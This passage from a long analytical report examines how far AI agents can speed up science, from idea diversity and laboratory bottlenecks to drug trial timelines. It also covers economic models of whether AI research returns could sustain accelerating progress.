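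Chen and colleagues tried to create more variety by starting five agents from five different human ideas. They sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them. At first the methods were about as varied as an equal split among 3.7 families, compared with 2.8 when all five agents started from the same idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, the variety had fallen to the equivalent of 1.3 families, and the agents had gained nothing from the different starting points.

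Convergence isn't always a mistake, since agents that find a good approach should use it. But it makes the later copies work more like one researcher making small adjustments than like a varied community. Training can reduce variety further. According to *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models rewarded for ideas that worked began to propose simple, safe ones. Their average result improved but their best result didn't, and in research the best result usually matters more.

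Forcing agents to be original has had mixed effects. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that an AI judge found too predictable. The winning methods scored at least as well as before. But in the simulated conversations, the method found under this rule was much safer than the usual one for one problem and worse for the other.

Sharing results may help more. Five agents working on one problem closed 23% of the gap when they could see each other's results, and 17% when they couldn't. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than six percentage points.

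### How judgement and numbers trade off

A calculation shows how much judgement limits the value of having more ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a laboratory can pursue only one, so it picks the one that looks best. Let r be the correlation between how good the ideas look and how good they are, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing. If m is the expected quality of the best idea, the expected quality of the chosen one is r × m. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average idea.

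| Number of ideas | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.77 |

A laboratory with perfect judgement and three ideas does slightly better than one with an r of 0.2 and 10,000 ideas. If the cost of AI work falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume, a laboratory could afford 100 times as many ideas in a little over three years. At an r of 0.2, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 would raise the expected quality from 0.50 to 0.77, while increasing r to 0.5 with the original 100 ideas would raise it to 1.25.

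In this calculation, weak judgement also does more harm than duplicated effort. If only 200 of 4,000 ideas are distinct, the best one falls from about 3.6 standard deviations above average to about 2.7, a loss of a quarter. With an r of 0.2, the loss is four-fifths.

A fast and reliable test can bring r close to 1 however poor the researcher's own judgement is. *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this from repeated attempts by language models. The models solved roughly the same number of additional problems with each tenfold increase in attempts, but only if something could verify the answers.

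The bell curve may underestimate the value of running more copies in science, where a few ideas can be worth far more than all the rest. It could also overestimate that value, because more copies won't help if a model never produces the right kind of idea. Tadepalli made this point about first-year students.

Kanke's study includes a small direct test of whether several copies of a weaker model can match a stronger one. Working alone, GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged 0.7 proposals out of five that were sound, valuable and new. A team of four Lunas, in which two drafted proposals, a third criticised them and a fourth made the final selection, averaged 2.0. This was still below the 3.0 that GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model from the same company, averaged on its own. Of Luna's experiments that ran properly, 38% gave informative evidence, compared with 74% of Sol's.

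Across all six models, teams cost over 50% more than single agents, and the average improvement in their proposals could have been due to chance. Kanke also cites a study by Tran and Kiela, who found that one agent often does as well as several when both have the same total computing. Kanke's teams each consisted of copies of one model, and mixing models might improve the proposals more. The two strongest OpenAI models proposed most of the experiments that weren't obvious, while the auditing models more often recommended a larger follow-up study for experiments by the two Claude models.

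Quantity has therefore partly made up for weaker judgement in tasks where people have chosen the measure and each attempt quickly gets a reliable score. Chen's agents are the clearest example, though TasteVal suggests that AI is no longer clearly worse than people at choosing experiments in such tasks to begin with. No study here shows quantity making up for poor judgement about whether a question is worth asking or whether a failed idea deserves a better test.

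That could change quickly, because stronger models are now available than the agents that failed in July. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. For now, AI companies seem to divide the work in much the same way. Kanke cites an assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, in which METR found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

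## How far laboratory work holds back AI-assisted science

AI agents do their best research when each attempt quickly gets a score. In most laboratory science, getting that score means setting up an experiment and waiting for the result, so more AI reasoning may mostly produce ideas that nobody has time to test.

Mihai Codreanu and colleagues looked for signs that laboratory work is holding back AI-assisted science in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, counted 2,690 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*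 that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Someone who saves seven hours out of forty does the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which would leave less than 5.25 of the seven hours. This percentage was highest in the health and life sciences, where checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

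### What the survey can show

The answers show where scientists feel held up, but are a weaker guide to how much faster science would go with more laboratory time. Codreanu's team recruited people through online panels, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented. Only 7% of the sample used AI rarely or never. People also misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer.

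A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad for science. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI gives it thirty to choose from instead of twelve. The number left over grows from two to twenty, but with good judgement the laboratory can pick a better ten than before. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

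In a survey that people often cite as evidence of a laboratory bottleneck, fewer than a quarter of scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint. The share was about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Many of the scientists who named other constraints probably don't work in laboratories.

Publication records point to a larger effect than seven hours a week. James Evans of the University of Chicago and his colleagues searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified almost 310,000 that had used AI, according to Physics World. Researchers who adopted AI published three times as many papers on average. But scientists with more money and larger teams may be quicker to adopt new tools, and they would publish more anyway. The number of papers is also a poor measure of discovery, particularly when AI makes papers easier to write.

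### Predicting structures instead of measuring them

AlphaFold is the best example of AI replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Scientists usually had to measure the shape by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, which could take months or years, and some proteins never formed usable crystals. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Two years later Google DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

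The system had learned from around 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over about sixty years and stored in a public database, or roughly one measured structure for every 1,200 predictions. It also used DNA sequences from many species, which are cheap to collect. These sequences helped because two positions in a protein that tend to change together during evolution are probably touching in the folded shape. The test also depended on experiments, because the judges compared the predictions with newly measured structures that the contestants hadn't seen.

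A better learner might have needed fewer measurements. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later trained an open copy of AlphaFold on about 10,000 structures, less than a tenth of the usual number, and it lost surprisingly little accuracy. That suggests biologists could have had something like AlphaFold decades earlier if they had known the algorithm and had the computers and DNA sequences. However, AlphaFold's designers had the full collection of structures to test the algorithm on as they developed it, and it isn't clear that anyone could have found it with much less data.

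AlphaFold gives a confidence estimate for each part of a prediction, so researchers know where they still need an experiment. Getting equally trustworthy estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which is based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. Finding a protein's shape is also an early step in most biology. Researchers who predict what the protein does in a living body still have to make it and test it there.

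An AlphaFold for whole cells may be much harder to build than the one for proteins. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. The best way to study its state is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables, which gives a single snapshot of a cell that constantly changes course. Plesa argues that existing instruments can be fast, harmless to the cell, or broad in what they measure, but never all three at once. If he is right, a robot that repeats today's measurements a billion times won't produce the data an AI would need to predict how one cell behaves. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that achieving the century of biological progress in a decade that Dario Amodei envisions would require much faster experiments and better datasets.

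### How much of a discovery is already in the data

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence behind modern gene editing. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database, and that the AI worked mostly on its own. Anthropic's experts don't yet know what the system does, so nobody can say whether it will be useful.

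The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a different account from a research group in Copenhagen, which says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings influenced the search, the group deserves part of the credit for the discovery. Otherwise, the agents independently found something that specialists also considered worth four years of work, which would be good evidence of the agents' skill.

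Either way, other people had already collected the organisms and sequenced their DNA, so the agents could recognise an unusual arrangement of genes in the database without any new experiment. To learn what the enzymes do, someone has to make them and watch them work. The Copenhagen group's four years suggest that this takes much longer than finding the genes, as it did with CRISPR.

Google DeepMind describes a similar case involving José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent, and within two days it gave him five possible explanations. Its top-ranked explanation was his team's unpublished conclusion, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species.

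Google DeepMind says this insight would have saved the team years. It might have, but Penadés knew which explanation was right only because his team had done the experiments. A laboratory that started with Co-Scientist's list would have avoided some false leads, but it would still have had to prove the right answer. The time saved would depend on how much of the decade the team spent on false leads and how much on proving the answer.

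Some fields need fewer new experiments because the evidence already exists and someone only has to find it. Inc. Russia reports that the historian Mark Humphries asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned album of Canadian scenes from 1808. The artist had been unknown for over two centuries. In 22 minutes the model suggested a French aristocrat, the vicomte de Chabot, partly because of a footnote in a 2014 thesis. Humphries checked this by ordering the archive papers, where he found a diary entry in which de Chabot described making one of the drawings.

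Biology has few examples as clear as that. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short". Noah Smith, who expects a golden age of science, also calls the results so far "very minor, preliminary efforts".

### Laboratories run by robots

Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the experiments themselves. In a closed loop, an AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one.

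In a 31-day chemistry project, Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one let two AI systems choose a promising direction for themselves, with robots to do the practical work. The AI developed a way to form bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom, in one vessel rather than in several separate steps. It planned 384 experiments in half an hour, but most of the first reactions failed. Chemists worked out that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the AI adjust the conditions. They ended up with 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

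Half an hour is less than a thousandth of 31 days. If a chemist had needed a week to plan the same experiments, the AI's faster planning would have shortened the project from about 38 days to 31. The AI could therefore contribute mostly by choosing a good reaction to study. The failed first round also shows that an expert who notices why something isn't working can help.

Google DeepMind offers one direct comparison between drugs chosen by a human and by its AI system, Co-Scientist. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted to find existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's picks worked in tests on human liver cells, and neither of his did. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If the AI had picked three of the five at random, it would have included both of the drugs that worked 30% of the time.

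Faster experiments are less useful if the results are misinterpreted. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that it had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had misinterpreted X-ray measurements and that many of the products were known compounds.

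Some laboratory measurements can be made millions at a time. Chemists can attach a DNA barcode to each of millions of molecules, mix them all with a protein in one tube, wash away those that don't stick, and read the barcodes of the rest. *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet iXBT, reports that the American company Leash Biosciences has tested 6.3 million molecules on almost 1,000 proteins and collected more than 44 billion measurements. But doctors need to know much more about a drug than whether it sticks to a protein.

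Leash has used its measurements to build Minos, a set of simulated research tasks in which AI agents choose experiments and receive real past results. Agents completed about 100,000 series of experiments in six weeks, while a single series in an ordinary laboratory can take months. The agents chose unpromising experiments and didn't always change their strategy when results contradicted their predictions. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents gave up sensible hypotheses too easily. In both cases, the agents misjudged how much weight to give new results. Such mistakes matter little in a simulation, but in a real laboratory each bad choice uses up materials and weeks of time.

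These are the company's own figures, and the simulation is limited by its data. An agent can use it to find out how a tested molecule behaved, but not to reliably predict how an entirely different kind of molecule would behave.

Robots also can't yet do most laboratory work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. He added that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Joop's *Zetten we AI in om de wetenschap betrouwbaarder te maken*, a Dutch opinion piece against animal testing, describes an early attempt to go further, in which the company Exin Therapeutics connected an AI agent to a robot arm, a camera and an injection system. The agent chose a gene therapy for a mouse with epilepsy, decided where to inject it,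 and carried out the injection after a vet had opened the skull, though this doesn't show that the treatment works.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects humanoid robots to handle mice and slice tissue within a few years, which would let every laboratory run day and night. Each laboratory would then have 168 working hours a week instead of 40, about four times as many, but tumours would still grow at the same rate.

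### Where the years go in drug development

The investor Cathie Wood said in an interview that developing a new drug takes 13 years and costs about $2.4 billion, including the cost of failures (Jain, 2026, *Cathie Wood Says AI Could Cut Drug Costs by $1.8 Billion*). She expects that within five years, AI and DNA sequencing will cut the time to eight years or less and the cost to $600–700 million. Her company owns shares in firms that would benefit.

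Her figure of 13 years is close to a widely used estimate that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. They also estimated how likely a project is to pass each stage.

| Stage | Years | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1: mainly safety, in a few people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2: first tests of whether it helps patients | 2.5 | 34% |
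| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Review by regulators | 1.5 | 91% |

The total is 13.5 years. If AI made everything before the first human trial instantaneous, 8 years would remain, the top of Wood's range. To get below 8 years, companies would have to shorten the trials or the review. They can already save time at the start. The company Absci says it aims to go from AI-designed antibodies to laboratory-tested candidates in as little as six weeks.

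AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. On these estimates, about 12% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If better choices doubled the success rate in phase 2 from 34% to 68%, that share would rise to about 23%. Each drug would still take as long to develop, but about twice as many would reach the market from the same number entering trials.

Drugs discovered with AI have a mixed early record in clinical trials. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted those that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had, which is close to the usual rate. AI may have been better at designing safe molecules with good drug-like properties than at finding the biological cause of a disease. But ten drugs are too few to be sure, and companies began developing them with much older AI systems.

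A later result is more promising. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a phase 2 trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company had used AI to find the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger trial might not confirm the benefit.

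Yanay Ofran, a computational biologist who has worked on AI drug discovery for 15 years, doubts that any drug started today with AI tools will be on the market in five years, though he says ten might be enough. He founded Biolojic Design, which has just signed an agreement with Eli Lilly worth up to a billion dollars, so he has a commercial reason to sound optimistic. In Globes' *המדען הישראלי שחתם השבוע עם אלי לילי*, he says that phase 3 takes most of the time and money. By the Lilly estimates, it takes only 2.5 of the 13.5 years on average, but trials in heart disease can last much longer. He says that to prove a drug prevents heart attacks, a company has to recruit people at risk and wait until enough of them have one, and that nothing can shorten the wait.

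More money can shorten some clinical trials by paying for more participants, provided that there are enough patients and the drug starts working soon after people take it. Suppose a trial needs to record 1,000 heart attacks, and 3% of participants have one each year. With 10,000 participants it takes about three years and four months, but with 40,000 it takes ten months. This is partly how Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID-19 vaccine so quickly. They enrolled about 43,000 people while the virus was spreading fast, and had the 170 cases they used for their main analysis in under four months. But a drug that slowly clears the arteries over five years needs a trial of about that length, however many people join.

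Researchers could also avoid the wait by measuring something that changes earlier, such as a substance in the blood. Ofran replies that scientists would first have to show that the substance predicts heart attacks in people, which would itself take more than five to ten years. Improving such a measure doesn't always improve health. In a trial of 15,000 people, Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, but more people died among those who took it than among those who didn't, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2006.

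However, doctors only have to validate a good marker once. After they showed that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts illness, companies could test new HIV drugs in less than a year instead of waiting for people to develop AIDS. As with AlphaFold, years of slow measurement made later research much faster. If AI found similar markers for other diseases, validating each one would still take years, but every later drug for the same disease might be tested faster.

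### Which delays can get shorter

The causes of delay in a laboratory differ a great deal in how much anyone can do about them.

| Cause of delay | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | Moving liquids between tubes | Robots |
| Queues | Waiting for time on a shared instrument | Money for more equipment |
| Measurements that a computer can predict | The shape of a protein | Prediction, once there is enough data to learn from |
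| Growth | Human cells that divide about once a day | A faster-growing organism, if it gives the same answer |
| Breeding | Mice with a new mutation | Better genetic tools |
| Rare events | Heart attacks in a trial | More patients |
| Slow change in each person | Ageing | A validated early marker |

The time spent waiting for cells to grow often depends on the method. Human cells take about ten days to divide ten times, which turns one cell into about a thousand, while the bacterium *E. coli* takes less than four hours. A researcher who wants to produce a protein can often use the bacterium, but one who studies human cancer usually can't. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* attributes biology's slow progress partly to these natural timescales of hours to days, and partly to patents and high profit margins, which give companies less reason to make experiments cheap.

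Work with mice is slower still. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese column about AI and biologists, says that establishing, breeding and examining one line of genetically modified mice can take three years. Part of the reason used to be that researchers crossed a mutation into a standard strain for about ten generations, which took around two years at roughly ten weeks per generation. They could halve the number of generations by checking each litter's DNA and breeding from the most suitable pups. With CRISPR, they can often skip those crosses by making the mutation directly in an embryo of the right strain. These methods have removed most of the waiting, even though the mice grow no faster. Someone who wants to know how the mutation affects old mice still has to wait about two years for them to age.

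This makes it risky to treat today's laboratory timetable as the least time a much better scientist would need, and equally risky to assume that a technique like CRISPR could be found to shorten every delay.

Much then depends on whether AI can invent such methods. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026), a LessWrong writer interested in enhancing human intelligence, considers what would happen if AI kept getting faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable without changing in kind. He expects that such AI would speed up some biological tasks by 10 or even 100 times or more, but would speed up designing novel experiments and understanding concepts "only a bit". He invites experts to give their own opinions.

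A hypothetical project shows the effect of these uneven speedups. Suppose reading, programming and data analysis take 40% of the time and become 100 times faster. Designing experiments and working out concepts take 10% and become 1.2 times faster, while laboratory work takes the other 50% and doesn't change. The whole project becomes only 1.7 times faster. If robots and better methods also made the laboratory work three times faster, the project would be almost four times faster than it was originally, and designing experiments and working out concepts would take about a third of the time instead of a tenth.

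## Whether research gets harder faster than AI researchers improve

In most fields, discoveries get harder over time because researchers make the easy ones first, though estimates of how much AI speeds up a project usually leave this out. How far AI goes beyond parity therefore depends partly on whether AI researchers improve or multiply quickly enough to make up for the rising difficulty. This matters most in AI research itself, where one discovery can improve the AI researchers that make the next.

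### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this effect in a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. If a technology keeps improving at the same percentage rate while more and more people work on it, research productivity must be falling.

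Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a well-known example of research getting harder. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

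This result depends on treating steady percentage growth as normal, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions. After 25 doublings, a chip had over 30 million times as many transistors as at the start, and the 25th doubling added about 17 million times as many as the first. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one added almost a million times as many transistors as a researcher in the 1970s did. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research became far more productive.

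Percentages are the better measure if each doubling is worth about the same to users. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites evidence that this is roughly true of computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, performance improved linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses falling research productivity to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad accepts that one cause of the decline is the growing body of knowledge researchers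 have to handle, and that AI could cope with this better than people. But he calls the underlying difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents", so a new kind of researcher would still face it.

Thorstad also thinks it is risky to project fast growth far ahead. World population had been growing faster and faster, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Instead, the growth slowed. He makes a similar complaint about David Chalmers's example of Alan Turing, whose small advantage in ability supposedly led to the computer. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

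These are good reasons to doubt that AI will improve by many orders of magnitude in a few months. They are much less relevant to Kruel's question, since an AI could be substantially better than human researchers without runaway growth. Thorstad himself says that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

### Returns to research

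Genewein and colleagues reply that the supply of artificial researchers can grow much faster than the supply of human ones. The chip industry took about four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, partly through higher spending on hardware, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year. Genewein and colleagues also give a more cautious rate of fourfold a year, at which this would take about two years.

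Research gets harder with each discovery, not with each passing year, and the comparison leaves this out. If a field made discoveries twenty times as fast, it would also use up the easy ones twenty times as fast. So 18 times as many researchers are enough only if the field gets no more than 18 times harder while they work.

Economists estimate the returns to research, meaning how many times a technology doubles each time total research effort doubles. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the returns were about five. Suppose chips had been able to do the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as many researchers. Each doubling of effort would then have supplied far more researchers than the next doubling required. This calculation ignores the factories and equipment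 that real chipmakers also need, but it shows that research can get much harder and still, in principle, support accelerating progress.

The same reasoning applies to AI software. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed set of chips without duplicating effort, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the returns determine how long later doublings take.

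| Returns | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

With returns of 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the wait stays the same. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so the wait doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the laboratory still has 16 times as many AI researchers after 15 years, without adding chips. Slowing software progress is therefore different from a ceiling near the human level.

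With returns of 2, the waits shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, which is physically impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between one generation of AI and the next rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes at least six months, because a laboratory has to train and test a new model, progress can still accelerate. AI might double in efficiency in one generation, quadruple in the next and improve eightfold in the one after that, which is faster than exponential growth but never becomes infinite.

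### When AI can do only part of the research

In these examples, AI does all the work. Tadepalli's model describes the earlier period, when people still have to do some of it. It gives the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

The model starts with an equation for the pace of progress:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

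| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of AI technology |
| dA/dt | How fast that level is rising |
| R | Research output |
| λ | The allowance for duplicated effort, which is 1 if there is none |
| β | How quickly research gets harder as AI advances |
| δ | A constant |

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ / A^β. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, AI that is four times as advanced needs twice the research output to grow at the same percentage rate.

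AI research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share of them, α (alpha), and people have to do the rest. On its tasks, AI does as much work as X human researchers could. X is the computing power available to run AI multiplied by efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power. The human staff, L, and the computing power are both fixed.

Each 1% rise in A makes AI η% (eta) more efficient at the tasks it can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% (mu). Doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency.

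Tasks can only partly make up for one another. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), of 0.61, a figure from Epoch AI's model of automation. Nobody has measured it for the tasks of AI research. With unlimited computing power, research output would then reach at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, the exponent is 1/0.39, or about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the maximum is 2^2.56, or about 5.9 times what the people would produce alone. If AI can do 90%, the maximum is 10^2.56, or about 370 times. The maximum for half the tasks is more than 2 times because, as in Benjamin Jones's model, plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage of work on others.

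Both figures depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0, meaning that tasks can't replace each other at all, the limits are only 2 and 10. If σ is 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they are 59 and about 760,000. The limit of 370 is therefore more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

His full formula also gives research output when computing power is limited. The table uses a σ of 0.61 and shows output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce without AI.

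| AI workforce | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human staff | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | About 210 | About 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | About 370 | About 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing its workforce from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff raises output by about a third, because people can't keep up with the other half. But when the AI workforce is only 10 times the human staff, enabling it to do 99% of tasks instead of 90% makes almost no difference, because the same workforce has to cover more tasks.

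Progress can keep accelerating only if two kinds of returns are both above 1. Efficiency returns, λη/β, measure how fast the AI workforce grows compared with the difficulty of research. Capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), measure how fast the limit set by human work rises. If either is below 1, progress eventually slows, however high the other is.

At full parity, α reaches 1 and the human bottleneck disappears. Research output is then L + X, so adding an AI workforce 1,000 times the size of the human staff raises output to 1,001 times what the humans produce alone. Tadepalli says his model isn't suited to this case, since it lets α approach 1 but never reach it. Still, once people no longer limit the work, his condition for efficiency is the one that matters for what happens next. Economists use the same condition when they assume from the start that AI does all the research.

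### Estimates of the returns

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research effort by comparing how fast AI has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. He estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5 times a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4 times a year. These rates give efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A value of 1.07 means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

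If the true value is 1.07, the acceleration would be hard to notice for years. The fourth doubling in the earlier table still takes ten and a half months. After ten years, efficiency would have doubled almost 13 times, compared with ten times if each doubling took a year.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

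The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. It depends on the assumptions that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and that longer tasks are always harder. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scores. Choosing a research question might take an expert an afternoon, but could be one of the last things AI learns to do well. The calculation for very long tasks uses only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours.

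To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges for each input.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and on historical data. A firmer result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck. Progress kept accelerating in none of the draws where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85% of draws where it was in the fastest fifth.

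Published estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ more than tenfold. One estimate, based on the prices of freely downloadable models, is that the computing needed to reach a fixed score falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Some of the same researchers also retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 appears only in large models. The part that doesn't depend on model size was 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9% a year. If better software helps mainly as models grow, software progress might also slow at a laboratory whose computing power stopped growing.

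Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the case after parity, in which AI does all AI research. Tadepalli lists their estimate of the returns to software research as between 1 and 4, which would mean anything from steady progress at 1 to rapid acceleration at 4. He also lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of these are above 1, but their ranges are wide, and several include values below 1.

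These estimates also come from years when laboratories were adding both computing power and people. If the extra experiments drove much of the progress, the returns to adding researchers alone would be lower. Tadepalli mentions a calculation that counts computing power for experiments as part of research effort, which means effort has grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year instead of 2.4. His estimate of efficiency returns would then fall from 1.07 to 0.8, and progress that seemed just able to sustain itself would slow down.

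### Computing power for experiments

In Tadepalli's main model, computing power is used only to run AI researchers. But those researchers also need it to test their ideas, usually by training models. If a company's computers are already busy with experiments, a million more AI researchers may mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labor can substitute for computing power in AI research. More careful thought might let a laboratory run fewer or smaller experiments. But some ideas may work on small models and fail on large ones, so the laboratory would still need to run large experiments to test them.

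They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time, and they used the companies' responses to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. The second is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

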